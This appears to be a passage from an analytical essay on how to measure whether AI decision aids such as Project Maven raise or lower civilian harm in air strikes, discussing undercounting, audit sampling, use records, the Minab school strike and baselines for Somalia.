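Chance makes the test harder to pass. With 120 recorded harmful strikes per thousand in one group and 84 in the other, the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.54 to 0.91. A drop in detection from 60 to 55 percent would make the result compatible with no benefit. An advocate should therefore apply the test to the smallest benefit in the interval, a ratio of 0.91, as well as to the headline figure.

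Critics who cite a recorded rise in harm also have to consider whether detection improved. Airwars found that recorded civilian harm in Somalia rose as Maven arrived, but part of the rise could have come from closer attention. Amnesty International, for example, sent researchers to Mogadishu in 2018 to look for deaths the US military had missed. Better detection can explain only a limited increase, though. If a record already catches 80 percent of harmful strikes, catching the rest would raise the count by a quarter, so a doubling would have to be mostly real or come from more false reports.

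Uneven undercounting can exaggerate the difference between military campaigns. Using official American figures, Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that US strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia were more than 20 times as likely to kill civilians as those in Iraq and Syria. The Intercept suggested that this might be because the CIA carried out some of the strikes in the first group. But outside counts were about 15 times the official one in Iraq and Syria (1,787 deaths against 119), and only four to seven times the official one for the covert campaigns (474 against 64 to 116). If the outside counts are right, the twentyfold gap shrinks to between five and ten, though this is a rough correction because the periods don't match exactly.

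In medicine, differences in how carefully doctors look for harm can change its recorded rate by more than most claimed benefits. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* (Mohan, Guru and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of patients who received drugs to prevent blood clots. The recorded share who developed clots anyway ranged from 5.5 to 20.7 percent, depending on how intensively doctors looked for them. In most of the studies, doctors scanned only patients who seemed to need it, but in one they scanned everyone twice a week. The patients differed too, so scanning may not explain the whole gap. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, cites a study in which recorded infection rates rose with the quality of the audit, so a hospital that audits poorly can appear safer than one that audits well.

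### Why detection might change when the aid arrives

An aid that speeds up strikes leaves less time to examine each one. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) reports that after one intense series of strikes in Iraq, it took ten people to reconstruct three days of bombing and work out whether a coalition bomb had hit a particular building. At the height of the war against ISIS, fairly junior officers with little training handled hundreds of reports a day, according to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), a commentary by two of the same researchers. If an AI aid lets a force strike ten times as many targets, the force needs far more investigators to detect the same share of civilian casualties.

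The United States has instead cut its civilian harm staff. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that Central Command's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to its commander, Brad Cooper. In May 2026 Cooper told senators that there was one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used in the war with Iran. Airwars had recorded hundreds of harmful incidents there by July, though Israel was also bombing Iran. An advocate could divide one by 13,629 and get a very low rate of harm, but the rate would be low mostly because so few people were looking. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) reports that two unnamed officials expect the backlog from Iran to be far worse than the one from Yemen, and that one of them thinks it will last for years.

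Maven didn't cause the Pentagon to cut these jobs, but the cuts came while the military was expanding its use of Maven. A comparison of the Iran war with earlier campaigns would therefore mix the effects of the cuts with those of Maven.

The choice of targets also affects how many casualties are counted. In Afghanistan in 2010, investigators on the ground found civilian casualties in 21 cases where analysts had already reviewed video from the air, and the analysts had missed them in 19. Those 21 cases were not a random sample, but McNerney and colleagues give the plausible explanation that aerial video doesn't show people under a collapsed roof. Analysts are much better at detecting casualties in the open or in vehicles.

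An aid that leads a force to bomb more buildings can lower the recorded rate of harm without saving anyone. Suppose investigators detect 70 percent of harmful strikes on vehicles and 20 percent of those on buildings. Without the aid, 150 harmful strikes hit vehicles and 50 hit buildings, so the record lists 115. With the aid, 50 hit vehicles and 150 hit buildings, so the record lists 65. Harm seems to have fallen by 43 percent, although the true total is still 200 and the detection rates have not changed. Comparing results separately for each type of target would remove the error.

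In remote places, there may also be nobody to report what the cameras missed. A 2018 Pentagon review of 191 accepted incidents from the war against ISIS found that military sources had identified all but 23. Yet outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017, because the large incidents tended to be strikes on buildings. If a decision aid helps a force strike where journalists and humanitarian groups can't go, some of the deadliest incidents may go unrecorded.

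An aid can also affect how hard people look for casualties after a strike. RAND points out that officers who judged the risk to civilians to be low beforehand have little reason to spend time searching. Software that rates a strike as safe could discourage searching in the same way. It may also find so many new targets that commanders send the drone to the next one instead of leaving it to film the rubble.

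Some effects of AI aids would make civilian harm easier to detect. Planned strikes leave an intelligence file and an estimate of the likely damage, whereas McNerney and colleagues report that video of strikes in self-defence was often hard to find. If an aid lets a force plan more of its strikes in advance, investigators will have more records to examine. AI can also help directly by speeding up assessments of the civilian environment. In an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to produce them by 97 percent, according to The Intercept. Staff who know who lived in a building can more easily notice that those people are missing. But the exercise measured speed rather than detection, and the Pentagon has abandoned a database that would have stored information about civilian harm.

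Time alone can make the aid look safer than it is, because the strikes that used it are usually the most recent and investigators have had less time to find the victims. The Pentagon at first acknowledged fewer than 500 civilian deaths for 2017 across all its wars. A year later it put the 2017 number at 793 for Iraq and Syria alone, according to Mother Jones' *When It Comes to Counting Dead Civilians*. An analyst can reduce this bias by comparing records of the same age, such as the deaths the force had accepted one year after each strike.

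### The survey of strike sites near Mosul

The surest way to find out how many harmful strikes a record misses is to visit strike sites whether or not anyone has reported harm there. For *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) did this in three places in northern Iraq that ISIS had recently lost: the centre of the small town of Shura, the centre of the larger town of Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood in eastern Mosul. They visited all 103 sites that air strikes had hit in these areas while ISIS was in control.

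They worked street by street and checked satellite images from before and after the strikes to avoid missing destroyed buildings. They left out damage from artillery, ground fighting and demolitions, including houses that neighbours had pulled down in revenge because ISIS members had lived there. At each site they interviewed survivors and witnesses and searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS, such as weapons and the remains of fighters. Informants gave them more than 100 sets of coordinates for suspected ISIS positions, which they compared with the places the bombs had hit. They then checked each reported death with local officials, security forces or health workers.

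The Iraqi air force had been bombing the same areas, so the researchers also had to establish who had carried out each strike. Analysts at the coalition's air base in Qatar compared the 103 sites with their strike log and classed a site as a probable coalition strike if the log had an entry within 50 metres.

| | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 (20%) | at least 21 |
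| Sites within 600 metres | 65 | 15 (23%) | at least 54 |
| The coalition's own figures for Iraq | more than 14,000 | 89 (0.6%) | 466 |

The coalition counted civilian deaths in one of every 157 strikes. Khan and Gopal found them in one of every five, a rate 31 times as high. They could find no ISIS target near about half of the deadly strikes, and many of the strikes in that half seemed to result from poor or outdated intelligence. One informant had reported a mortar under some trees near Qaiyara's rail yard. ISIS moved the mortar before the coalition struck, and the bombs killed a couple and three of their children.

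Khan and Gopal used the wider radius because the log was unreliable. Its nearest entry to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, even though the coalition had posted a video of a direct hit on the plant. The wider radius may include some Iraqi strikes, but the share of deadly strikes is about the same with either radius, so misattributed strikes are unlikely to explain the result.

Renner objects that 103 strikes are very few beside the campaign's 118,000 munitions. The size of the campaign hardly matters here, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. Small samples do leave a lot to chance, and with six deadly strikes out of 30, the true share could be anywhere from about 10 to 37 percent. But even 10 percent would be about 15 times the official rate.

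Khan and Gopal's choice of sample matters more. They didn't pick the three places at random, and all three were built-up areas. The official rate covers all of Iraq, including strikes far from any houses, so part of the 31-fold difference may be real. Other features of the sample probably lowered the rate they found. It excluded western Mosul, where the bombing may have killed the most civilians, and every strike after December 2016, when the coalition let more commanders call in strikes. Most people had left Shura before most of the bombs fell. Gopal adds in *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an Airwars interview with both journalists, that the coalition had unusually good informants in this region because of a local tribe's long ties with US forces.

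Witnesses might have hidden the presence of ISIS to make the dead look innocent. But the authorities had let only some residents return, and Khan says those who did tended to support the government. Relatives of ISIS members had fled or were in camps, so the survey probably missed some deaths among their children.

The 31-fold figure is therefore a weak guide to how much the record missed. The coalition's own classification of the same strikes is a better measure. When Khan and Gopal spoke to Airwars in December 2017, the coalition had not acknowledged any of the 75 civilian deaths they found across the 103 sites. If it carried out the 15 deadly strikes within the wider radius, it had acknowledged deaths from none of them. Allowing for chance, its detection probability for strikes like these was probably below 20 percent. If only the six strikes within 50 metres are counted, that limit rises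 to about 40 percent.

The coalition didn't dispute the individual cases. Khan and Gopal had sent it names, photographs and witnesses' contact details more than a month before publication, and received no comment on them. According to Human Rights Watch (2017), the coalition later defended its record in an email, saying that unlike ISIS it works to reduce the risk to civilians. That is true, but it is irrelevant to how many deaths the coalition missed. Jeffrey Harrigian, the general who commanded US air forces in the region, was more helpful when the journalists met him. He said that officers see what is visible from the air, while reporters talk to people on the ground, and that finding the truth takes "a combination of both".

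### Correcting a record with an audit sample

Khan and Gopal's survey covered only one campaign, so it can't show whether detection differs between strikes with an AI aid and strikes without one. To find out, a force would need an audit sample from each group, meaning a random selection of strikes whose outcomes investigators examine independently and in depth.

Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes and its record lists 20 of them as harmful. Auditors pick 100 of the other 980 at random, visit every site, and find that 15 of the strikes hurt civilians:

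- 15 ÷ 100 × 980 = 147 harmful strikes missing from the record
- 147 + 20 = 167 harmful strikes in all

The official record includes about 12 percent of these strikes. Because the auditors visited only 100 sites, the total is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 110 to 250. But even the low end is more than five times the official figure of 20. The auditors should also visit the sites of the 20 recorded strikes, in case some are false reports.

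Suppose the force carries out another 1,000 strikes with an AI aid, and the record again lists 20 as harmful. This time the auditors find harm at only ten of the 100 other sites they visit, which gives an estimated total of 118 harmful strikes and a rate ratio of 0.71. These figures suggest a substantial benefit that the record misses, but the interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.3, so the aid may have increased harm. With ten times as many strikes and audits, the same results would narrow the interval to between about 0.6 and 0.9, which would be good evidence that the aid reduces harm. That would require 2,000 site visits. Khan and Gopal's investigation took 18 months to cover nearly 150 sites, so at that pace about 13 such teams would need 18 months. Auditors could save some work by visiting a larger share of the bombed buildings, where most of the missing harm is likely to be, and weighting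 the results to correct for this.

Some sites will be too dangerous to visit, and they may well be the ones where most people died. If auditors reach only 80 of the 100 sites in the first sample and find harm at 12, they could assume that the rest are similar and arrive at the same total of 167. But if none of the 20 unvisited strikes caused harm, the total would be about 138, and if all of them did, about 334. Auditors should publish both figures. They can narrow the gap by interviewing people who have fled the area, or by working with local officials and aid groups.

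Auditors also need a complete list of strikes to sample from, and it must accurately record which ones used the aid. The coalition's log would not have been good enough. A spokesman told Khan and Gopal that one gap arose because aircraft had carried out several strikes within an hour and the log included only one. Auditors sampling from such a log would miss the victims of the other strikes. The investigators who visit the sites also shouldn't know which strikes used the aid, because if they expect the software to save lives, they may search the rubble less carefully where it was used.

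## Knowing which decisions the AI influenced, and whose error it was

Auditors who visited every bombed building in a campaign would learn how many strikes hurt civilians, but not whether an AI decision aid influenced those strikes. To learn that, they need a use record, which is a log of which decisions the aid influenced and how. Without one, they can calculate a harm rate for the whole campaign, but they can't sort the strikes into the two groups that a rate ratio compares.

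Recording whether software influenced each strike would be enough for a crude comparison. More detail helps because software can influence a decision in several ways. It may propose a target that nobody had thought of, move one up a list, summarise the documents about it, or fail to show a needed warning. A good entry would give the strike's number in the operations log, what the software displayed, who saw it, and what that person did next. These records should also include proposals that officers rejected, since they show how often people catch bad suggestions.

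### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States began striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan killed three people. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old college student who was standing a few metres away. His brother identified the remains, which the family took two days to gather.

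Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Project Maven's algorithms had helped to find the targets: "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation with The Independent, the US military had never before said publicly that algorithms helped find the targets of individual strikes. In 2025 the Pentagon admitted that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty. Airwars identified him as al-Rawi, whose family had a letter of condolence from the Department of Defense. The Pentagon's count for 2024 includes only two civilians, one of them a man in Iraq who appears to be al-Rawi.

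Together, Moore's remark and the Pentagon's admission would be the first acknowledgement by any armed force that it had killed a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. The journalists asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that there had been a comprehensive internal investigation and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

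Both statements could be true, despite seeming to contradict each other, if nobody recorded where the software was used. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and reports that investigators have not looked into the technology used to choose targets. Investigators who don't ask about software are unlikely to find signs of it, so the first statement is weak evidence that officers chose the car without AI.

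Moore's remark doesn't prove the opposite. Computer vision may have found threats at other sites that night and played no part in choosing the car. Even if it did pick out the car, it may have done so correctly, while the planners failed to notice the man beside it.

Part of a use record may already exist. In 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If analysts copied that label into the target file, and planners copied it into the strike log, an investigator could find it years later.

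### What wrong labels do to the comparison

Suppose an aid cuts the share of strikes that are harmful from 20 percent to 10 percent. A force carries out 1,000 strikes with it and 1,000 without it, and investigators find every harmful strike. But the clerks who later reconstruct which strikes used the aid mislabel 30 percent of each group.

| Label in the record | Strikes that used the aid | Strikes that did not | Recorded harm rate |
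|---|---|---|---|
| With the aid | 700 (70 harmful) | 300 (60 harmful) | 13% |
| Without the aid | 300 (30 harmful) | 700 (140 harmful) | 17% |

The apparent gap between the groups shrinks from ten percentage points to four, which hides 60 percent of the benefit. As a proportion, harm appears to have fallen by 24 percent when it really fell by 50 percent, which hides slightly more than half.

When the two groups are the same size and the same share of labels is wrong in each:

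recorded difference = true difference × (1 − 2 × share of wrong labels)

At 50 percent the labels are no better than coin tosses, and the two recorded rates are equal. The formula can also recover the true difference from the recorded one. If an analyst checks a random sample of strikes against the full planning files and finds 30 percent of the labels wrong, dividing the recorded difference of four points by 0.4 gives the true difference of ten.

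Far fewer wrong labels can hide as much of the benefit when one group is small, as the aided group will be when a force has just bought the software. If only 100 of 1,000 strikes used the aid and 10 percent of the labels in each group are wrong, the record correctly lists 90 strikes as aided and wrongly adds 90 of the 900 unaided ones. These 180 strikes have a harm rate of 15 percent, against nearly 20 percent for the rest, so again about half of the benefit is hidden.

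Random errors in labeling which strikes used the aid make a real difference in harm look smaller, but on average they don't create a difference where none exists. Errors that depend on how the strike turned out can create one. Suppose 1,000 strikes use the aid and 1,000 don't, and the aid has no effect, so 100 strikes in each group are harmful. After a disaster, journalists and lawmakers look hard for AI, so every harmful strike that used the aid is labeled correctly, while clerks overlook the aid in 30 percent of the harmless ones. The recorded rates of harm are then 13.7 percent with the aid (100 of 730) and 7.9 percent without it (100 of 1,270), so the aid appears to have raised harm by nearly three quarters.

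A deployer could produce the opposite result by labelling all the harmless strikes correctly but wrongly denying that AI had influenced 30 of the 100 harmful ones. The harm rates would become 7.2 percent with the aid and 12.6 percent without it, an apparent fall of 43 percent. If Maven did flag the car near al-Rawi, filing his death under Central Command's first statement would be this kind of error. Making each entry in the use record before anyone knows what the strike did would prevent both distortions.

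### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged seven to 12, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike. After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room. Just Security describes three missiles, but a UN fact-finding mission counted two, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

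Airwars spent months checking the identities of the dead. It named 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The 34 adults included 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168 (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). The UN mission also reported 157 dead, 123 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, 120 of them children.

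Other figures are higher. In March The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Airwars gives 168 as the top of its range for all deaths, while state media gives it for children alone, so somebody may have confused the two. The count of 157 is the firmest because it comes from a list of names that other people can check.

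By 2016 the school had its own entrance and a fence separating it from the Revolutionary Guard naval base it had once belonged to, according to Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026). Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Images from December 2025 show people playing in the yard. The school also had a website and was active on social media, Air Force Times reports. Yet the data that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied to Central Command still showed the building as part of the base. Officers reportedly used that data to produce the strike coordinates without checking it against newer images.

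An American intelligence analyst had spotted the change in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst recorded it in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

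Three people told CNN that MIDB and MARS also carried more general warnings that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use, and that senior officers bypassed these warnings for the sake of "expediency". According to Xinhua's account of the CNN report, Pentagon leaders kept pressing for more targets in the last stage before the war. Analysts hurried to update the targets that most directly threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and left lower-priority sites for later. Some of the information on those sites was ten years old when the war began.

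In the first weeks, reports mostly blamed people. Former officials and others familiar with the campaign told Semafor in March that those who gather intelligence and compile target lists were at fault. The article argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were nonetheless examining whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. Just Security reported that officials thought this unlikely, but warned that software could have passed on the old classification and made it look better supported than it was.

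Later accounts implicated Maven in the error. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the site was among those Maven recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. The civilian harm specialists, whose team the Pentagon had cut, did not assess the site. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which relays American reporting from September, adds that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

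The early and late accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, Maven apparently turned it into a recommendation, and people approved that recommendation. Semafor may well be right that a program built to detect schools would have found this one. But if the later reports are accurate, Central Command had a program that some of its staff wrongly believed was checking for such problems. Palantir's reply may fairly describe what the company agreed to supply, but the reply weakens the case for crediting Maven with preventing such errors.

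### What the Pentagon has not published

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. By 11 March a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, although President Trump had blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. Independent investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent, which carried CNN's reporting, attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. That explanation is hard to reconcile with CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026), which reported in July that leaders had held off on ordering the usual review of the intelligence behind the strike.

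*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covered one request for the results that month. In October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

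More than 120 House Democrats asked on 12 March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target. The best public answer, from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, omits most of what a use record would contain. It doesn't establish whether Maven singled out the school from a mass of data or repeated an entry from a list that an officer had loaded, nor whether the screen showed how old the images were. Public accounts also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that worked with Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reports that it helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

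It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. If the vetting took place and missed the school, the check itself is faulty. If it didn't take place, officers may have thought the software had made it unnecessary, or they may have been in a hurry.

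Even a complete report on Minab would cover only one strike on a day with more than 1,000 targets. To learn whether Maven made such mistakes more or less common, investigators would need to know how many other targets had equally old data and how many of those the reviewers removed. Larry Lewis, whose work on civilian harm at CNA long predates this war, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. In his view, a force that doesn't assess its AI-assisted operations can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

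### Three rules for assigning the error

One rule attributes a harmful error to the aid only if the aid's output was wrong. Former officials seem to be applying something like this rule when they tell O'Connor that AI-supported systems largely performed their tasks as programmed. The rule is convenient for engineers, who can compare an output with a known answer. But at Minab the result depends on the answer used. A recommendation to bomb the site was wrong according to the ground truth but right according to the database that Maven was given. People applying the rule also tend to overlook missing warnings, because there is no output to mark as wrong.

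Another rule attributes an error to the aid whenever a person relied on it. This covers cases where staff trusted Maven too much, but it would also attribute the bombing of a school to Maven even if the same officers would have bombed it when working by hand from the same database. Investigators would have to rely on the memories of people who may prefer to blame a machine. The rule also makes any widely used aid look bad. If a force starts using an aid for every strike and its harmful errors fall from 100 one year to 50 the next, critics could say that AI errors rose from none to 50.

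The remaining option is to assign the error to neither and compare whole ways of working: the strikes the force plans with the aid and those it plans without it. Working with the aid includes the databases, the reviewers, the time pressure and whatever the staff believe the software is checking. Every harmful error counts against the way of working in which it happened, whoever was at fault. If the later reports about Maven are right, Minab counts as one harmful strike planned with the aid.

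Suppose a force makes 70 harmful errors in 1,000 strikes that it plans with an aid:

| How the error happened | Harmful errors |
|---|---|
| The aid mislabelled something and an officer believed it | 10 |
| The aid correctly repeated an outdated record and an officer trusted it | 30 |
| An officer made the mistake without relying on the aid | 30 |

A vendor can report ten errors under the output rule, which judges outputs against the data the aid received, and a critic can report 40 under the reliance rule. Neither count shows whether civilians are safer, because neither depends on how many harmful errors the force made before. If it used to make 100 per 1,000 strikes, the rate ratio is 0.70 and the error rate has fallen, but if it used to make 50, the ratio is 1.40 and the error rate has risen.

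Comparing whole ways of working is a suitable way to study harm because an aid affects more than the outputs it gets right or wrong. It can lead an officer to skip a check, or give the officer time to make one. The software also prevents some mistakes, which lowers the total but doesn't show up in a list of AI errors. With this comparison, investigators also don't have to settle a dispute between an armed force and its supplier over who should have noticed an old photograph.

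It also needs a simpler use record, because the force only has to log which way of working it used for each strike. A strike that a unit planned with Maven counts as aided even if the officer ignored the screen. The way of working is much easier to record at the time than whether somebody relied on a recommendation. Central Command could not supply even this simpler record for the strike that killed al-Rawi.

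A favourable rate ratio would not excuse anyone for Minab, because courts have to ask who knew what and who had which duty, however few mistakes the force makes overall. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security argued, before the reports of bypassed warnings, that a mistake based on old data would not meet the intent requirement for that charge, but that an officer who neglected a duty to verify the target could face a court-martial.

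A designer who wants to improve the aid also needs to know where each error began, which a ratio of 0.70 doesn't show. The ten wrong labels in the example require better image recognition. For the 30 outdated records, the designer could connect the analysts' tools to the target database, show the age of the evidence beside each recommendation, or block a strike until somebody has looked at a recent image. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. The other 30 errors might need a different tool altogether, or more reviewers. To choose among these fixes, the designer needs the detailed use record, which shows what the software displayed and what the officer did next, and has to test the parts separately.

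## Compared with what: choosing a fair baseline

A force that has logged which strikes it planned with an AI decision aid still needs something to compare them with. The ideal baseline is the counterfactual, in which the force handles the same targets without the aid, but nobody can observe it because each strike happens only once. Analysts have to use some other set of decisions instead, and their choice can determine whether the aid appears to reduce harm.

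The counterfactual also differs from strike to strike. If Shabibi is right that human observers missed the van at Barisha, the van might have driven on without Maven, and two men might still be alive. A fair baseline there is probably no strike. At Minab, officers working by hand from the same outdated database might have bombed the school anyway, so a fair baseline is the same strike planned by hand.

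### Five baselines for the same campaign

Suppose a force uses an AI aid to plan 300 strikes in one year, and 30 of them (10 percent) harm civilians. These figures and the baselines in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Harm rate without the aid | Rate ratio | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same force a year earlier | 12% | 0.83 | Did harm per strike change when the aid arrived? |
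| Another force's campaign | 20% | 0.50 | Is this campaign less harmful than that one? |
| The same planners, working alone on the same 300 targets | 11% | 0.91 | Does the aid improve decisions about a given target? |
| A larger team of human reviewers, on the same targets | 6% | 1.67 | Would more people have protected civilians better? |
| Not striking | No strikes | None | How much harm did the strikes themselves do? |

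The campaign is the same in every row, but the aid seems to halve the rate of harm in one row and raise it by two thirds in another.

The year before the aid was introduced is the easiest baseline to find, because it requires only a date. But comparing against it mixes the aid's effect with the effects of everything else that changed around that date, including the rules for strikes and the enemy's behaviour.

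Comparisons with another campaign are harder to trust because both the wars and the records differ. For 2018, the Pentagon admitted killing 76 civilians in Afghanistan and 42 in Iraq and Syria, which made Afghanistan look nearly twice as deadly. But outside counts reversed the order. The UN attributed 393 deaths in Afghanistan to US strikes, while Airwars found more than 800 credibly reported deaths in Iraq and Syria, according to a news report archived in Airwars' *Military Reports*.

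Kenya and the United States have both bombed Somalia, but Kenya's campaign can't yet serve as a baseline for the American one. Neither force has a reliable harm rate until it is settled who carried out which strikes. A UN analysis counted 74 air strikes there between January 2016 and October 2017, with 57 civilian casualties, and blamed Kenyan forces for 42 of the casualties, according to a news article preserved by News Sniffer. The UN classed only 14 of the 74 strikes as US-supported, whereas Airwars lists 47 air strikes by known or suspected US forces in the same months.

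Giving the same targets to planners with and without the aid removes these problems and is the best way to learn whether the software improves judgement. But it leaves out targets that only the software would have found, such as the van at Barisha.

The comparison with a better-staffed human process matters most to whoever decides what to buy. If, as Sankar says, one person can now do planning that used to take 50, a force could assign the other 49 to check who lives near each target. In Afghanistan, changes to the rules reduced civilian harm by 20 percent without any AI. An aid might lead to less harm than an overworked team but more than a team with enough reviewers. A force that cuts its reviewers when it buys the aid weakens the human process and so makes the aid look better by comparison.

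Not striking is the right baseline for strikes that would not have happened otherwise, but people can still be killed when there are no strikes. In October 2017 a truck bomb planted by al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group linked to al-Qaeda, killed more than 350 people in Mogadishu. General Stephen Townsend, then about to take over US Africa Command, told senators in 2019 that air strikes had helped to reduce car bombings in the city by a third the year before, according to The Intercept. Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, thought the strikes might cause more instability. A full comparison would include both the civilians killed in the strikes and those who would have died in attacks the strikes prevented, but nobody has a good count of the second group.

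### Somalia before and after Maven

The baseline in the Somalia investigation is the same force before it had the aid. Maven's software arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces worked, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that month with those for the two years after.

| | Before Maven | After Maven | Change |
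|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times |

Deaths roughly tripled because the number of strikes grew by a factor of 2.39 and deaths per strike by a factor of 1.32 (2.39 × 1.32 = 3.16). If each strike had still killed 0.39 civilians on average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike for the other 19.

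Chance could easily explain the rise in the share of harmful strikes. The published proportions imply about nine harmful strikes out of 64 before Maven and at least 31 out of 153 afterwards. If the later count was 31, the harmful share was 1.44 times as high after Maven as before, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.7 to 2.9. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap this large about three times in ten. An analyst would need nearly 600 strikes in each period to have a good chance of telling a rate of 14 percent from one of 20 percent.

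### Counting the strikes again

Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* lists each incident with its date, the type of attack and a range for the number of civilians killed. It has 68 entries for Somalia from December 2015 to mid-December 2017. Four of these are ground raids. The other 64 are air strikes, nine of them with reported harm, and the low ends of the ranges add up to 25 dead and eight injured, all of which matches the published figures.

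One of the excluded raids was at Bariire in August 2017, where ten civilians reportedly died. Another incident occurred on 6 December 2017, the month Maven arrived, when a vehicle exploded in a village in Lower Shabelle and killed at least five civilians. Airwars suspects an American or Kenyan strike, but Africa Command denies striking the area that day. The total of 25 deaths before Maven includes those five. If Maven was already running, they belong in the later period, and the toll rises fourfold, from 20 to 84, instead of threefold.

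With these entries, an analyst can also split the baseline at March 2017, when President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia.

| Period | Air strikes | With reported harm | Civilians killed, at least | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 to February 2017, older rules | 26 | 3 (12%) | 3 | 0.12 |
| March to mid-December 2017, looser rules | 38 | 6 (16%) | 22 | 0.58 |
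| The two years after Maven arrived | 153 | At least 31 (20%) | 79 | 0.52 |

The same records can support a critic or an advocate of Maven, depending on the baseline. Deaths per strike had more than quadrupled from their level under the older rules by the time US forces had Maven, but they fell by 11 percent if the comparison starts from the looser rules. The looser rules are the better baseline because the rules were then similar on both sides of the comparison, but 38 strikes are too few to support a claim of an 11 percent fall. The share of strikes with reported harm rose over the same months, so an advocate citing the fall would also be choosing the convenient measure.

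The pace of strikes is more revealing. Airwars' entries show 34 air strikes from July to mid-December 2017, before Maven could have had much effect. That is about six a month, roughly the same as in the two years after Maven arrived. The rise in strikes is consistent with Maven's goals of finding more targets and speeding up attacks, as Shabibi writes, but most of it happened before Maven arrived. Official figures show a similar pattern. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which recorded strikes in Somalia before Airwars did and whose reports Airwars hosts, had counted 32 strikes in 2017 by mid-December. All but two came after the start of July, which is more than five a month. Africa Command reported 47 strikes in 2018, or about four a month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). The number reached 63 in 2019, or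 about five a month, by an Airwars count cited in *Reports of Civilian Killed in US Airstrike Are al-Shabaab Propaganda, DoD Says* (2020).

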